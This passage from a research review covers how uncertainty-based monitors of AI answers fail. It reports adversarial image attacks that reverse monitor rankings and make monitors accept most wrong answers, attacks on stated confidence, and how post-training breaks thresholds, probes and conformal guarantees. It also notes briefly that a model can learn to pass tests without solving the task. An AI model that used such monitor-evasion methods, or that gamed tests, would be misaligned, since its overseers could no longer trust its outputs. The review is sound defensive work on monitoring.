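- a probe that also takes the answer into account.

An attacker who knows which answers are right can lower the model's confidence in those and raise it in the wrong ones, which gives an upper limit on the damage. A more realistic attacker does not know which answers are right and has to guess from the model's original confidence. The table gives the median AUROC before the attack, under an attacker without the correct answers, and under an attacker with them.

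| Model | GQA | VQAv2 | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-2B | 0.80 → 0.29 → 0.02 | 0.72 → 0.39 → 0.02 | 0.78 → 0.31 → 0.00 |
| Molmo2-4B | 0.78 → 0.35 → 0.01 | 0.79 → 0.37 → 0.04 | 0.80 → 0.29 → 0.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.83 → 0.33 → 0.01 | 0.76 → 0.35 → 0.02 | 0.75 → 0.30 → 0.00 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.75 → 0.43 → 0.06 | 0.77 → 0.44 → 0.09 | 0.73 → 0.36 → 0.01 |

The attacker with the correct answers reversed the ranking almost completely, and the AUROC fell below 0.5 in 83 of the 84 combinations of signal, model and question set. The middle figures cover only two of the seven signals, because only those two had separate data from which the attacker could learn what counts as high confidence. Their individual results ranged from 0.26 to 0.46.

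The attacker who doesn't know the correct answers lowers high scores and raises low ones. Completely reversing a ranking turns an AUROC of $A$ into $1 - A$, so this attack damages the best signals most. A signal with an AUROC of 0.80 would fall to 0.20, while one at 0.55 would fall only to 0.45.

### Right and wrong answers with the same wording

For each answer, the attack finds the lowest and highest confidence scores it can produce without changing the answer. Suppose the attacker can move a right answer's score anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9, and a wrong answer's anywhere between 0.2 and 0.7. Moving the right answer's score to 0.5 and the wrong answer's to 0.7 makes the wrong answer rank higher. If the wrong answer's score could reach only 0.45, the right answer would always rank higher.

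A signal can also get some information from the wording of the answer. If "no" is right more often than "yes" on some question set, giving every "no" a higher score would rank answers better than chance, and no fixed-answer attack could affect this. But it cannot help when a right answer and a wrong answer are both "no". Khanmohammadi and colleagues therefore split the pairs of right and wrong answers into those that share an answer and those that do not:

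$$\mathrm{AUROC} = w\,A_{\text{shared}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{different}}.$$

Here $w$ is the fraction of pairs that share an answer, and each $A$ is the AUROC on one group of pairs.

This formula helps explain the one result that did not fall below 0.5, from the answer-aware probe with Molmo on POPE. About half of the pairs shared an answer ($w = 0.525$), and the attack could make the scores overlap in only 36% of those pairs. The AUROC was 0.567 on same-answer pairs and 0.467 on the others, which gives 0.52 overall. That is statistically indistinguishable from chance, so the probe would have been useless as a monitor, though not misleading. For the same probe with InternVL on POPE, $w$ was about the same, but the scores overlapped in 99.8% of same-answer pairs and the AUROC fell to 0.002.

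On the other two question sets, Molmo's scores were also hard to merge on same-answer pairs, but few pairs had the same answer. The probe's AUROC fell to 0.29 and 0.25.

### How much of the reversal depends on token probabilities

Keeping the same answer fixes only the most probable token at each step, so the attack can still change the rest of the distribution. To test how much this mattered, the researchers also capped the KL divergence from the original distribution at 0.2 for every token of the answer. For the probe at the end of the answer, 62% of the reversal remained on average, and the probe's AUROC stayed below 0.5 in all 12 combinations of model and question set. With a cap of 0.05, 36% of the reversal remained. The attack can therefore mislead a probe while changing the output probabilities only slightly.

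The attack had mixed results on longer answers. When three of the models explained their reasoning, their answers were typically 77 to 97 tokens long, and only about 3% of the attack's steps left the answer unchanged. The fourth, Molmo, wrote longer answers without being told to reason. Token probability still fell below chance in all four models. The two probes also fell below chance in Gemma and Molmo, to between 0.38 and 0.43, but stayed between 0.58 and 0.62 in InternVL and LLaVA. Neither model size nor answer length explains the difference.

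### When the monitor does more harm than good

Khanmohammadi and colleagues set a monitor's threshold so that it accepted 10% of wrong answers on unaltered images. They then tested it on images from the attack on token probability, although the monitor used the combined signal. In the worst case, it accepted 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. If it also kept accepting the original 10%, it accepted about 86% of all wrong answers, up from 10%.

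With InternVL on POPE, the attack lowered the accuracy of accepted answers from 74.4% to 18.2%. Accepting every answer would have given 50%, because half of the test answers were wrong. With the results adjusted to each model's natural error rate, accepting every answer was still more accurate than using the attacked monitor in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, and in all 12 when the attack targeted the monitor's own signal.

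### Probes that are either robust or informative

One possible defence is to train a probe on attacked images and penalise changes in its score. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried four penalty strengths. On POPE with Gemma, the probe with the lightest penalty had an AUROC of 0.865 on normal images and 0.061 under attack. The penalty that worked best under attack raised the AUROC there to 0.385 but lowered it to 0.629 on normal images.

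No probe in any of the 12 combinations met the standard set in advance, which was an AUROC above 0.55 under attack and, on normal images, a better ranking than the wording of the answer alone would give. The closest probe, for LLaVA on POPE, had an AUROC of 0.536 under attack and 0.755 on normal images.

Unlike the probes used as training rewards, these probes read a model whose weights never change. A probe can become more robust only by giving less weight to the features that the attack can alter, and those features seem to carry much of the information about correctness. Retraining the vision-language model might separate that information from the features the attack can alter, but the study did not test this.

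### A second model as the check

An operator could instead ask a separate model to judge whether the answer is correct. The table shows the verifier's AUROC for all 12 pairs of answering model and verifier, and for the nine pairs in which the attacker could calculate exact gradients for the verifier.

| Attacker's access to the verifier | All 12 pairs | Nine pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.655 | 0.688 |
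| None | 0.571 | 0.589 |
| Can see its decisions | 0.601 | 0.620 |
| Can see its scores | 0.480 | 0.496 |
| Full access | 0.287 | 0.223 |

When the attacker had no access to the verifier, the images designed to fool the answering model did not reverse the verifier's ranking, whereas the answering model's own signal had an AUROC of about 0.05 on the same images. But the verifier was still a weak monitor, with an average AUROC of 0.571, and the attack removed more than half of its original advantage over chance. The average was slightly higher when the attacker could see the verifier's decisions, but this does not mean that such access helps the defence, because the two attacks used different methods and their results were close.

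An attacker that saw only the verifier's decisions could reverse its judgment on about half of the items. The items that did not change were mostly those on which the verifier had been most certain. In the strongest pair, they averaged 0.335 from the decision boundary, compared with 0.047 for the items that changed. Better verifiers therefore resist longer, but an attacker with full access reversed their ranking too.

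### Signals and conditions outside the main test

The main test did not include semantic entropy or other signals based on repeated sampling, which might respond differently. With the KL divergence capped at 0.2, Gemma's sampled answers behaved like those for the original images, yet 83% to 93% of the reversal in the internal signals remained. That attack would probably not have affected a signal based on comparing samples. An attack designed against sampling could still succeed, because a model's most likely answer can stay the same while its other answers become more or less common.

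The attack is also limited in practice because the attacker has to control the image and tailor the changes to each one, and changes made for one model do not work well on another. Compressing an attacked image as a medium-quality JPEG shrank the range over which the attack could move the score by between a quarter and two-thirds. The radiology monitor described earlier used semantic entropy and closed models, so it differs from this test in both its signal and the attacker's likely access.

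### Attacks on stated confidence

In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) tried to lower the confidence that language models state in words. Their main tests used Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 on medical, common-sense and misconception questions, and asked for confidence in four ways. The attacks made small changes to the prompt, such as synonyms, typos or missing words, and kept the changes that reduced the stated confidence. Unlike the image attacks, these attacks could also change the answer. The table gives averages, with drops in percentage points.

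| Models and change to the question | Average drop | Prompts with a drop | Drop on those prompts | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, synonyms | 5.8 | 29% | 18.5 | 22% | 35% |
| Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, mixed word changes | 7.6 | 43% | 17.6 | 42% | 74% |
| Llama 3 70B, mixed word changes | 4.7 | 33% | 13.2 | 27% | 62% |
| GPT-4o, mixed word changes | 4.8 | 38% | 11.1 | 13% | 33% |

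An 18-point drop in confidence would push many answers below a monitor's threshold, but most prompts were unaffected. The largest average drop, 29.5 points, came from adding a set of trigger words to Llama 3 8B's instructions. In that test, the model also changed every answer it had originally gotten right.

The results are hard to interpret because the largest drops in confidence occurred where the answer changed, and a new, wrong answer should get a lower score. Obadinma and Zhu also ran versions of the attack that targeted only confidence, and found that confidence's vulnerability did not depend strongly on whether the answer changed. All their attacks aimed to lower confidence, which mainly causes false alarms. They expected attempts to raise confidence to have less effect because the models were already highly confident.

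A more serious problem is that stated confidence sometimes barely changes when it should, so a monitor could easily let errors through. The researchers removed words from the questions, starting with the most important. Answers changed more and more often, but average confidence stayed within 15 points of its original level even when most of the question was gone. Attacks designed only to cause errors on a sentiment test reduced accuracy but lowered average confidence by no more than 5 points.

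Token-level signals may work better against attacks that change the answer. *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025) found that models were more uncertain on average when an altered prompt led them to a wrong answer than when they still answered correctly. Classifiers could detect successful attacks using uncertainty measures such as entropy, perplexity and token probability. Fixed-answer attacks are designed to remove this kind of signal.

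Obadinma and Zhu tested defences on Llama 3 8B against triggers written to look like natural text. Rewording the prompt did little to restore the original confidence, and neither did SmoothLLM, which makes random changes to the prompt. On prompts that nobody had attacked, rewording changed the stated confidence 34% to 92% of the time, depending on the questions and how the model was asked, and SmoothLLM changed it 72% to 100% of the time. Two filters, LLM-Guard and one that flags improbable text, missed most of the attacked prompts in most cases.

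### Ordinary changes to the prompt

A monitor can also fail without an attacker, but some ordinary changes to the input have little effect. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tested 19 uncertainty signals on Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini, using trivia and grade-school mathematics. Adding three earlier questions and answers to the conversation, or one or two random typos to each question, did little or no harm to how most signals ranked answers. Obadinma and Zhu's attack also used typos, but it kept only those that lowered confidence. The two studies also measured different things, since confidence can drop on every answer without changing the ranking.

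An instruction to answer confidently and without hesitation did more damage to uncertainty signals, especially those based on GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities. Signals that compare several sampled answers were less affected. Bakman and colleagues treat this instruction as an attack, and for GPT-4o-mini they used an automated search to find an effective wording. But a developer who wants a chatbot to sound decisive could write something similar without intending to affect the monitor.

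They also tested thresholds set on one kind of question and used on another. For each target catch rate, they chose a threshold on 500 questions and measured how far the actual catch rate on 1,000 trivia questions was from the target. The table gives the average gap in percentage points for Llama 3 8B.

| Signal | Threshold set on the same trivia set | Threshold set on search queries | Threshold set on mathematics |
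|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalized sequence probability | 3.0 | 9.3 | 10.3 |
| Semantic entropy | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| Probe | 4.6 | 2.9 | 14.2 |
| Verbalized confidence | 17.2 | 18.2 | 28.0 |

Averaging the signals can improve the ranking on ordinary questions. For GPT-4o-mini on trivia, the average of all 19 signals, after adjusting them to a common scale, scored 0.83 on a measure where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.77 for the best single signal. Averaging protects much less against an attacker who can move all the signals at once. Under such an attack, Khanmohammadi and colleagues' combined signal fell below chance, as did its components.

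## Recalibrating, refitting and auditing a monitor after the model changes

After a model changes, an operator can choose a new threshold, rescale the confidence scores or fit a new probe. These repairs differ in what they can restore and in how many labelled answers they need. None of them shows whether it has worked, so someone also has to check a sample of the answers.

### How a threshold fails without warning

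In Ma and colleagues' experiment, GRPO raised a model's average confidence on competition problems from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Suppose an operator had set a monitor before training to flag answers with confidence below 0.9. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, it would have flagged about 60% of answers at that point. After training, the reported variance implies that it would flag at most 14%, whatever the shape of the distribution, and probably far fewer. The model still got more than half of the problems wrong, so the monitor would miss at least three-quarters of the errors.

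When this happens, the system still scores every answer, and the shorter review queue looks like the benefit of a better model. An operator can detect the shift without labels by running the same few hundred questions through the old and new models and comparing the share of answers flagged. A large drop shows that the scores have moved, but not whether the new model's higher confidence is justified.

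The easiest response is to flag the same share of answers as before. If the old cut-off flagged 20% of answers, the new one is set at the 20th percentile of the new scores. This restores the reviewers' workload, but it restores the catch rate only if the scores still rank answers as well as they did and the model makes about as many errors as before.

### What temperature scaling can fix

Temperature scaling divides each option's logit $z_k$ by a number $T$ before converting the logits into probabilities:

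$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The operator chooses the $T$ that gives the correct options the highest average log probability on a set of labelled questions. A $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities. With two options and $T = 3$, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.82 and 0.90 becomes 0.68.

*Safety-Flag* (2026) fitted temperatures to general-purpose language models used to judge whether content was harmful. The best values ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, so all the models had been overconfident. The adjustment reduced their expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It did not change which items ranked as least certain, so it did not help decide which ones a person should review.

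With two options, temperature scaling never changes the order of the scores, so AUROC stays the same. With more options, the order of two questions can change. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.62, 0.127, 0.127 and 0.127 on one question, and splits its probability 0.60 to 0.40 between two options on another. At $T = 2$, the top probabilities become 0.42 and 0.55, so the second question now ranks higher. Applying an order-preserving map to the final scores instead keeps the ranking unchanged.

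If a monitor only compares scores with a cut-off, such a map has the same effect as moving the cut-off. Calibrated probabilities matter when the cut-off is derived from costs, as in Saketos and colleagues' deferral rule, which requires the actual frequency of right answers. A single temperature may not provide that for every kind of question. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that temperature scaling assumes the same miscalibration everywhere and that operators have to refit the temperature when the distribution shifts.

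In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a case where the ranking is the problem. They trained a model on HotpotQA with a reward for correctness, then tested it on medical exam questions, where it was right a little under 60% of the time. They wanted a confidence threshold at which 75% of the accepted answers would be right, but even when they accepted only answers with a stated confidence of 100%, just 66.6% were right. Temperature scaling lowered the top score from 1.00 to 0.62 but left the accuracy at that score unchanged.

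Their remedy was to retrain the model with RLSR, a reward that gives a right answer more points, and a wrong answer a larger penalty, the higher its confidence ranks within the training batch. On HotpotQA questions, the most confident 10% of answers were 66.0% accurate after RLSR, compared with 53.5% after RLCR and 45.5% after training on correctness alone. The RLSR model was therefore the best of the three for choosing which answers to accept, although its calibration was much worse than RLCR's (an ECE of 0.24, compared with 0.05).

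### Recalibrating without labels

Labels for a new model may be expensive, so several groups have used the pretrained model it came from as a reference. Pretrained models are often better calibrated on multiple-choice questions than the tuned models made from them. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) choose the temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities closest to the pretrained model's. Their method, DACA, uses only questions on which both models prefer the same option.

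Disagreements between the tuned and pretrained models can distort the fitted temperature, because changing the temperature can weaken a preference but not reverse it. Suppose the tuned model prefers option A of two, and the pretrained model gives A a probability of 0.3. Raising the temperature lowers the tuned model's probability for A towards 0.5 but never below it, so the best fit for this question is an infinite temperature. Enough questions like it would push the fitted temperature so high that the tuned model would be underconfident everywhere.

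Discarding the questions on which the two models disagree wastes data, though. In *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the models disagreed on a median of 29% of medical questions and 47% of mathematics questions. The method keeps these questions but gives them less weight. In the example, the pretrained model's support for A relative to its top answer is 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. If the same ratio averages 0.5 in other pretrained models, the question gets a weight of $0.43 \times 0.5 = 0.21$, while a question on which the models agree gets 1.

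| Questions | Tuned models | ECE unadjusted | ECE with DACA | ECE with SupportCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA (medical exams) | 12 | 0.319 | 0.067 | 0.051 |
| MathQA (word problems) | 7 | 0.264 | 0.078 | 0.057 |

*DiCal* (2026) reports a similar gain with a different method. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, ECE fell from 0.108 to 0.029, compared with 0.078 for DACA.

These methods recover most of the calibration that post-training removed, but they depend on the pretrained model being well calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues found that pretrained models were not calibrated when they reasoned step by step on mathematics, so using one as the reference could mislead an operator there. SupportCal has been tried only on tasks with a fixed list of options.

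### What a new probe can recover

A language model computes activations $h$, turns them into logits $z$ and picks an answer $a$. If $c$ is the correct answer, then

$$H(c \mid a) \ge H(c \mid z) \ge H(c \mid h),$$

where $H$ measures the uncertainty about $c$ that remains after seeing each quantity. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* uses this inequality to compare probes with outputs. Each step can lose information but cannot add any. The same holds for the step from logits to a single confidence score. If right and wrong answers have the same distribution of scores, no function of the score can separate them, however many labels the operator collects. A better signal has to come from an earlier step, such as the full set of logits or the activations.

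A score that ranks errors backwards is easier to repair. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* reports an AUROC of 0.308 for peak token entropy in one reasoning model, and reversing the sign of that signal would give 0.692. The operator needs labels to discover that the ranking is backwards, and if an attacker caused the problem, the attacker could reverse the signal again.

Even when a probe can detect a model's errors, the model's outputs may still contain the same information. *Decodable In-Context State* gives an example with two options that are equally often correct. The first option's logit is always 0, and the second's is −1 when the second option is correct and −2 otherwise. The model always picks the first option, with a probability of 0.73 when it is wrong and 0.88 when it is right. A probability threshold of 0.8 therefore separates every error from every correct answer, and even a perfect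 probe would add nothing.

A probe trained on the old model sometimes works on the new one without refitting. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models to detect harmful requests and applied them unchanged to two later versions of each, one trained on a reasoning model's solutions and one tuned to follow instructions. The direction separating harmful from safe requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by at most 0.027 on one set of prompts and 0.053 on another. These results may not carry over to probes for correctness, because training can change what a model knows, and so whether its answers are right, but not whether a request is harmful. Even if AUROC is unchanged, the old threshold may no longer work.

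If the old probe fails, a few hundred labelled examples may be enough to fit a new linear one, as with the toxicity probe that regained its ranking after retraining. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tested refitting under direct pressure. Training against a fixed probe shifted the activations until it no longer detected harmful answers. When the researchers fitted a new probe from scratch after every update, the harmful signal remained readable, although the probe's direction turned by up to about 90 degrees.

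Where a probe reads the activations also matters. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied how models represent the authorship of a text before and after post-training. Probes that read activations within the text performed about the same after post-training. At the last position before the answer, newly fitted probes did worse after post-training in four of six model families, on at least one set of texts. If a new probe performs poorly, an operator should therefore try other positions before concluding that the information is gone.

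*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) tries to avoid the need for new labels by using ordinary unlabelled text to map one model's activations to another's, then using that map to transfer the old probe. Simple probes with no settings to tune transferred best. More flexible maps matched the activations more closely but did not improve the transferred probes.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to set a threshold with a guaranteed success rate. Suppose an operator has 99 multiple-choice questions with known answers and scores each by how improbable the model finds the correct option. If a new question is of the same kind, its correct option's score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores, so there is a 90% chance that it is no higher than the 90th-lowest old score. If the system keeps every option that scores at or below that cut-off,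 the kept options include the correct one 90% of the time.

The argument works for a bad model as well as a good one, though a bad model will keep more options. It requires exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new case with any of the labelled ones would not change the probabilities.

A monitor needs a guarantee about the error rate among the answers it passes. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, obtain one by computing an upper bound on that rate for each candidate threshold and choosing the most lenient threshold whose bound is low enough. If $n$ labelled answers pass and a share $\hat R$ of them are wrong, one such bound is

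$$\hat R + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{2n}},$$

which fails with probability at most $\gamma$. If 1,000 answers pass and 30 are wrong, the observed rate is 3% and the 95% bound is 6.9%. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which uses the exact binomial distribution, is about 4%.

The more thresholds an operator tries, the more likely it is that one will look safe by chance. Dong and Shinnou's theorem corrects for this by using $\gamma = \delta/K$ for $K$ candidates and a total failure probability of $\delta$. The algorithm in their paper omits this correction and tries every score in the labelled set, so an operator should follow the theorem. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) avoids the problem by choosing thresholds on one set of questions, freezing them and computing the bounds on another.

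The bounds are also loose when a test includes few accepted answers. On the medical questions, Luo, Wu and colleagues report that RLSR met the 75% accuracy target with 78.9%, while RLCR missed it with 72.2%. But the thresholds were so strict that they accepted only 3.0% and 1.4% of the 1,273 test questions, respectively, which works out to 30 right out of 38 and 13 right out of 18. For RLSR, the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate is about 35%, well above the 25% that the target allows.

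A guarantee against confident wrong answers is of little use if the system rarely answers. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) bounds the share of all questions that receive a confident wrong answer, and notes that a system can meet any such bound by always abstaining.

### How a changed model breaks the guarantee

When the model changes, the old and new scores come from different distributions, so they are no longer exchangeable. This can happen without any training. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only the temperature and the quantization (storing the model's weights in fewer bits). They tested eight small models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with the target that the kept options include the correct answer 90% of the time. They did so 90.2% of the time when calibration and use had the same settings.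 When the settings differed, this fell to 63.9% on average and 50.8% in the worst case.

Suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the third is correct, and the system keeps every option with a probability above 0.05. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, so the third option falls to 0.02 and the system drops it. Training that sharpens a model's probabilities has a similar effect, and the operator cannot undo it by changing a setting back.

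Doula and Mühlhäuser's simplest remedy is to compute a threshold for every setting the system might use and adopt the most conservative one. The guarantee then holds for all of those settings, but this threshold keeps more options. Those settings don't include future versions of the model, so the monitor still needs new labels after training.

*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) addresses changes in the mix of questions. In a hallucination-detection test, the standard and adaptive methods both caught roughly the intended share on average, but the standard method's results varied more as the mix changed. The adaptive method is useful when users start asking about different subjects, but it doesn't correct for a model that has become more confident on the same questions.

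After training, an operator can restore the guarantee by labelling a fresh sample of the new model's answers and resetting the threshold. Fresh labels help less against an attacker who can query the system, because the attacker chooses inputs whose scores clear the current threshold, and these do not resemble a random sample of ordinary questions. If the operator changes the threshold, the attacker can search for inputs that clear the new one.

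### The cost of an audit

The most direct check is to draw a random sample of the answers that the monitor passed and find out how many are wrong. If a share $p$ of all passed answers are wrong, a sample of $n$ contains no errors with probability $(1-p)^n$. To bound the error rate at 1% with 95% confidence, the operator needs

$$0.99^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} = 298.1,$$

so 299 answers with no error found. The table gives the sample needed for other limits, and for audits that allow one or two errors.

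| Limit on the error rate | No errors allowed | One allowed | Two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

At five minutes per answer, checking 299 answers takes about 25 hours. The required sample size hardly depends on the total number of answers, as long as that total is much larger than the sample.

The operator has to decide in advance how many errors to allow. Suppose an auditor passes a monitor if 299 answers contain no errors, but after finding one error extends the sample to 473 and passes the monitor if no more turn up. A monitor with an error rate of exactly 1% would then pass 7.6% of the time, not 5%. Strict audits can also fail good monitors. If the true error rate is 0.5%, a sample of 299 contains no errors only 22% of the time, so an operator who expects a few errors should plan for a larger sample.

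A monitor can have a high miss rate even when only 1% of the answers it passes are wrong. Suppose it passes 9,000 of 10,000 answers, and 60 of the 1,000 it flags are wrong. If an audit shows that the error rate among passed answers is at most 1%, up to 90 of those answers could still be wrong, which would be 60% of all the errors.

Reviewers can miss errors too, especially fluently worded ones. If they catch only 80% of the errors in the outputs they review, an audit that finds no errors supports an upper limit of 1.25% on the error rate instead of 1%.

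Checking only flagged answers cannot reveal confident errors, although it takes less extra work because people review those answers anyway. Suppose a monitor flags 100 of 1,000 answers and 60 of those are wrong. The other 900 might contain no errors or 90, and the review would give the same result. Checking only flagged answers can also make a failing monitor look better. If 100 of 200 flagged answers were wrong before training and 9 of 10 are wrong afterwards, the share of justified flags has risen from 50% to 90%, but the monitor may have stopped catching nearly all other errors.

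### Keeping a signal in reserve

A developer can keep one uncertainty signal out of the reward and never use it to choose between models. Prasad and colleagues did the first of these by using separate probes for monitoring and for rewards. If confidence rises on the rewarded signal but many answers still score as uncertain on the reserved one, the developer has a reason to look at those answers.

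Keeping a signal out of the reward removes the direct incentive to change it, but training can still affect it through shared weights and the general sharpening of probabilities. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, token entropy collapsed even though it was not part of the reward.

Using the signal to pick a model also makes the signal a less independent check on that model, and the same is true of audits. Suppose ten checkpoints each have a true error rate of 1% among passed answers. Each has a 5% chance of passing the 299-answer audit, so the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. If a developer audits all ten and releases one that passes, the evidence for it is much weaker than the audit's 95% confidence suggests. Auditing the chosen checkpoint again on fresh answers restores that confidence.

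Other checks do not use the model's confidence. A test of the model's code gives the same result whether the model was 60% or 99% sure of the code. A calculator would catch the error when the model divides a third by a half and gets 6 in every sample. Suppose a monitor misses 50 of 100 errors, and an external check catches 60% of errors regardless of the model's confidence. With both in place, 20 errors reach users. If the second check were instead another uncertainty signal that is low on the same 50 errors, it would catch none of them.

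These checks also have gaps. Tests cover only some inputs, and a model trained to pass them may learn to do so without solving the task. Checking claims against sources leaves some unsettled. It also takes a lot of resources, which is why Prasad and colleagues trained probes to predict the results. This burden matters less in an audit, which needs to check only a few hundred answers. Asking another model for its opinion takes fewer resources than consulting sources but protects less, since an attacker with full access also reversed separate verifiers' rankings.

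### What developers publish

An outside operator could plan for some of these problems if developers reported how confidence changes between versions. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that every benchmark result should come with a calibration score, that leaderboards should add a column for it, and that reviewers should treat a missing score as a gap in a paper's methods. This would take little extra work, because the calculation needs only a confidence score and a correctness judgment for each answer, and most benchmarks already provide both. Calibration is harder to measure for long free-form answers, since researchers haven't settled what counts as the confidence or correctness of a whole text.

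They prefer calibration to AUROC, which they consider harder to interpret and less useful in deployment. For a monitor, AUROC seems the more useful of the two. They note that a model can push its ECE towards zero by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence, as the flat model does, but a monitor can't use that constant confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones. A leaderboard with both measures would serve operators better, and the miss rate at a threshold carried over from the previous version would be more useful still.

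They found no calibration results in their review of nine model releases, but they present the review as an illustration and allow that they may have missed isolated cases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September, was not in their review but follows the same pattern. It runs to about 200 pages, and its table of contents lists no evaluation of calibration.

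The card does report how often the model declines to answer. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57 on a test of factual questions without web access. The score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, with abstentions counting as zero. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

This score rewards answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, so it tests the model's judgment at a single threshold. Quite different results can also get the same score. A model that gets 70% right and 13% wrong and declines the rest scores 0.57, and so does one that never declines and gets 21.5% wrong. The card's breakdown into right, wrong and declined answers distinguishes these cases, but an operator who needs 95% accuracy can't use it to decide which answers to send for review.
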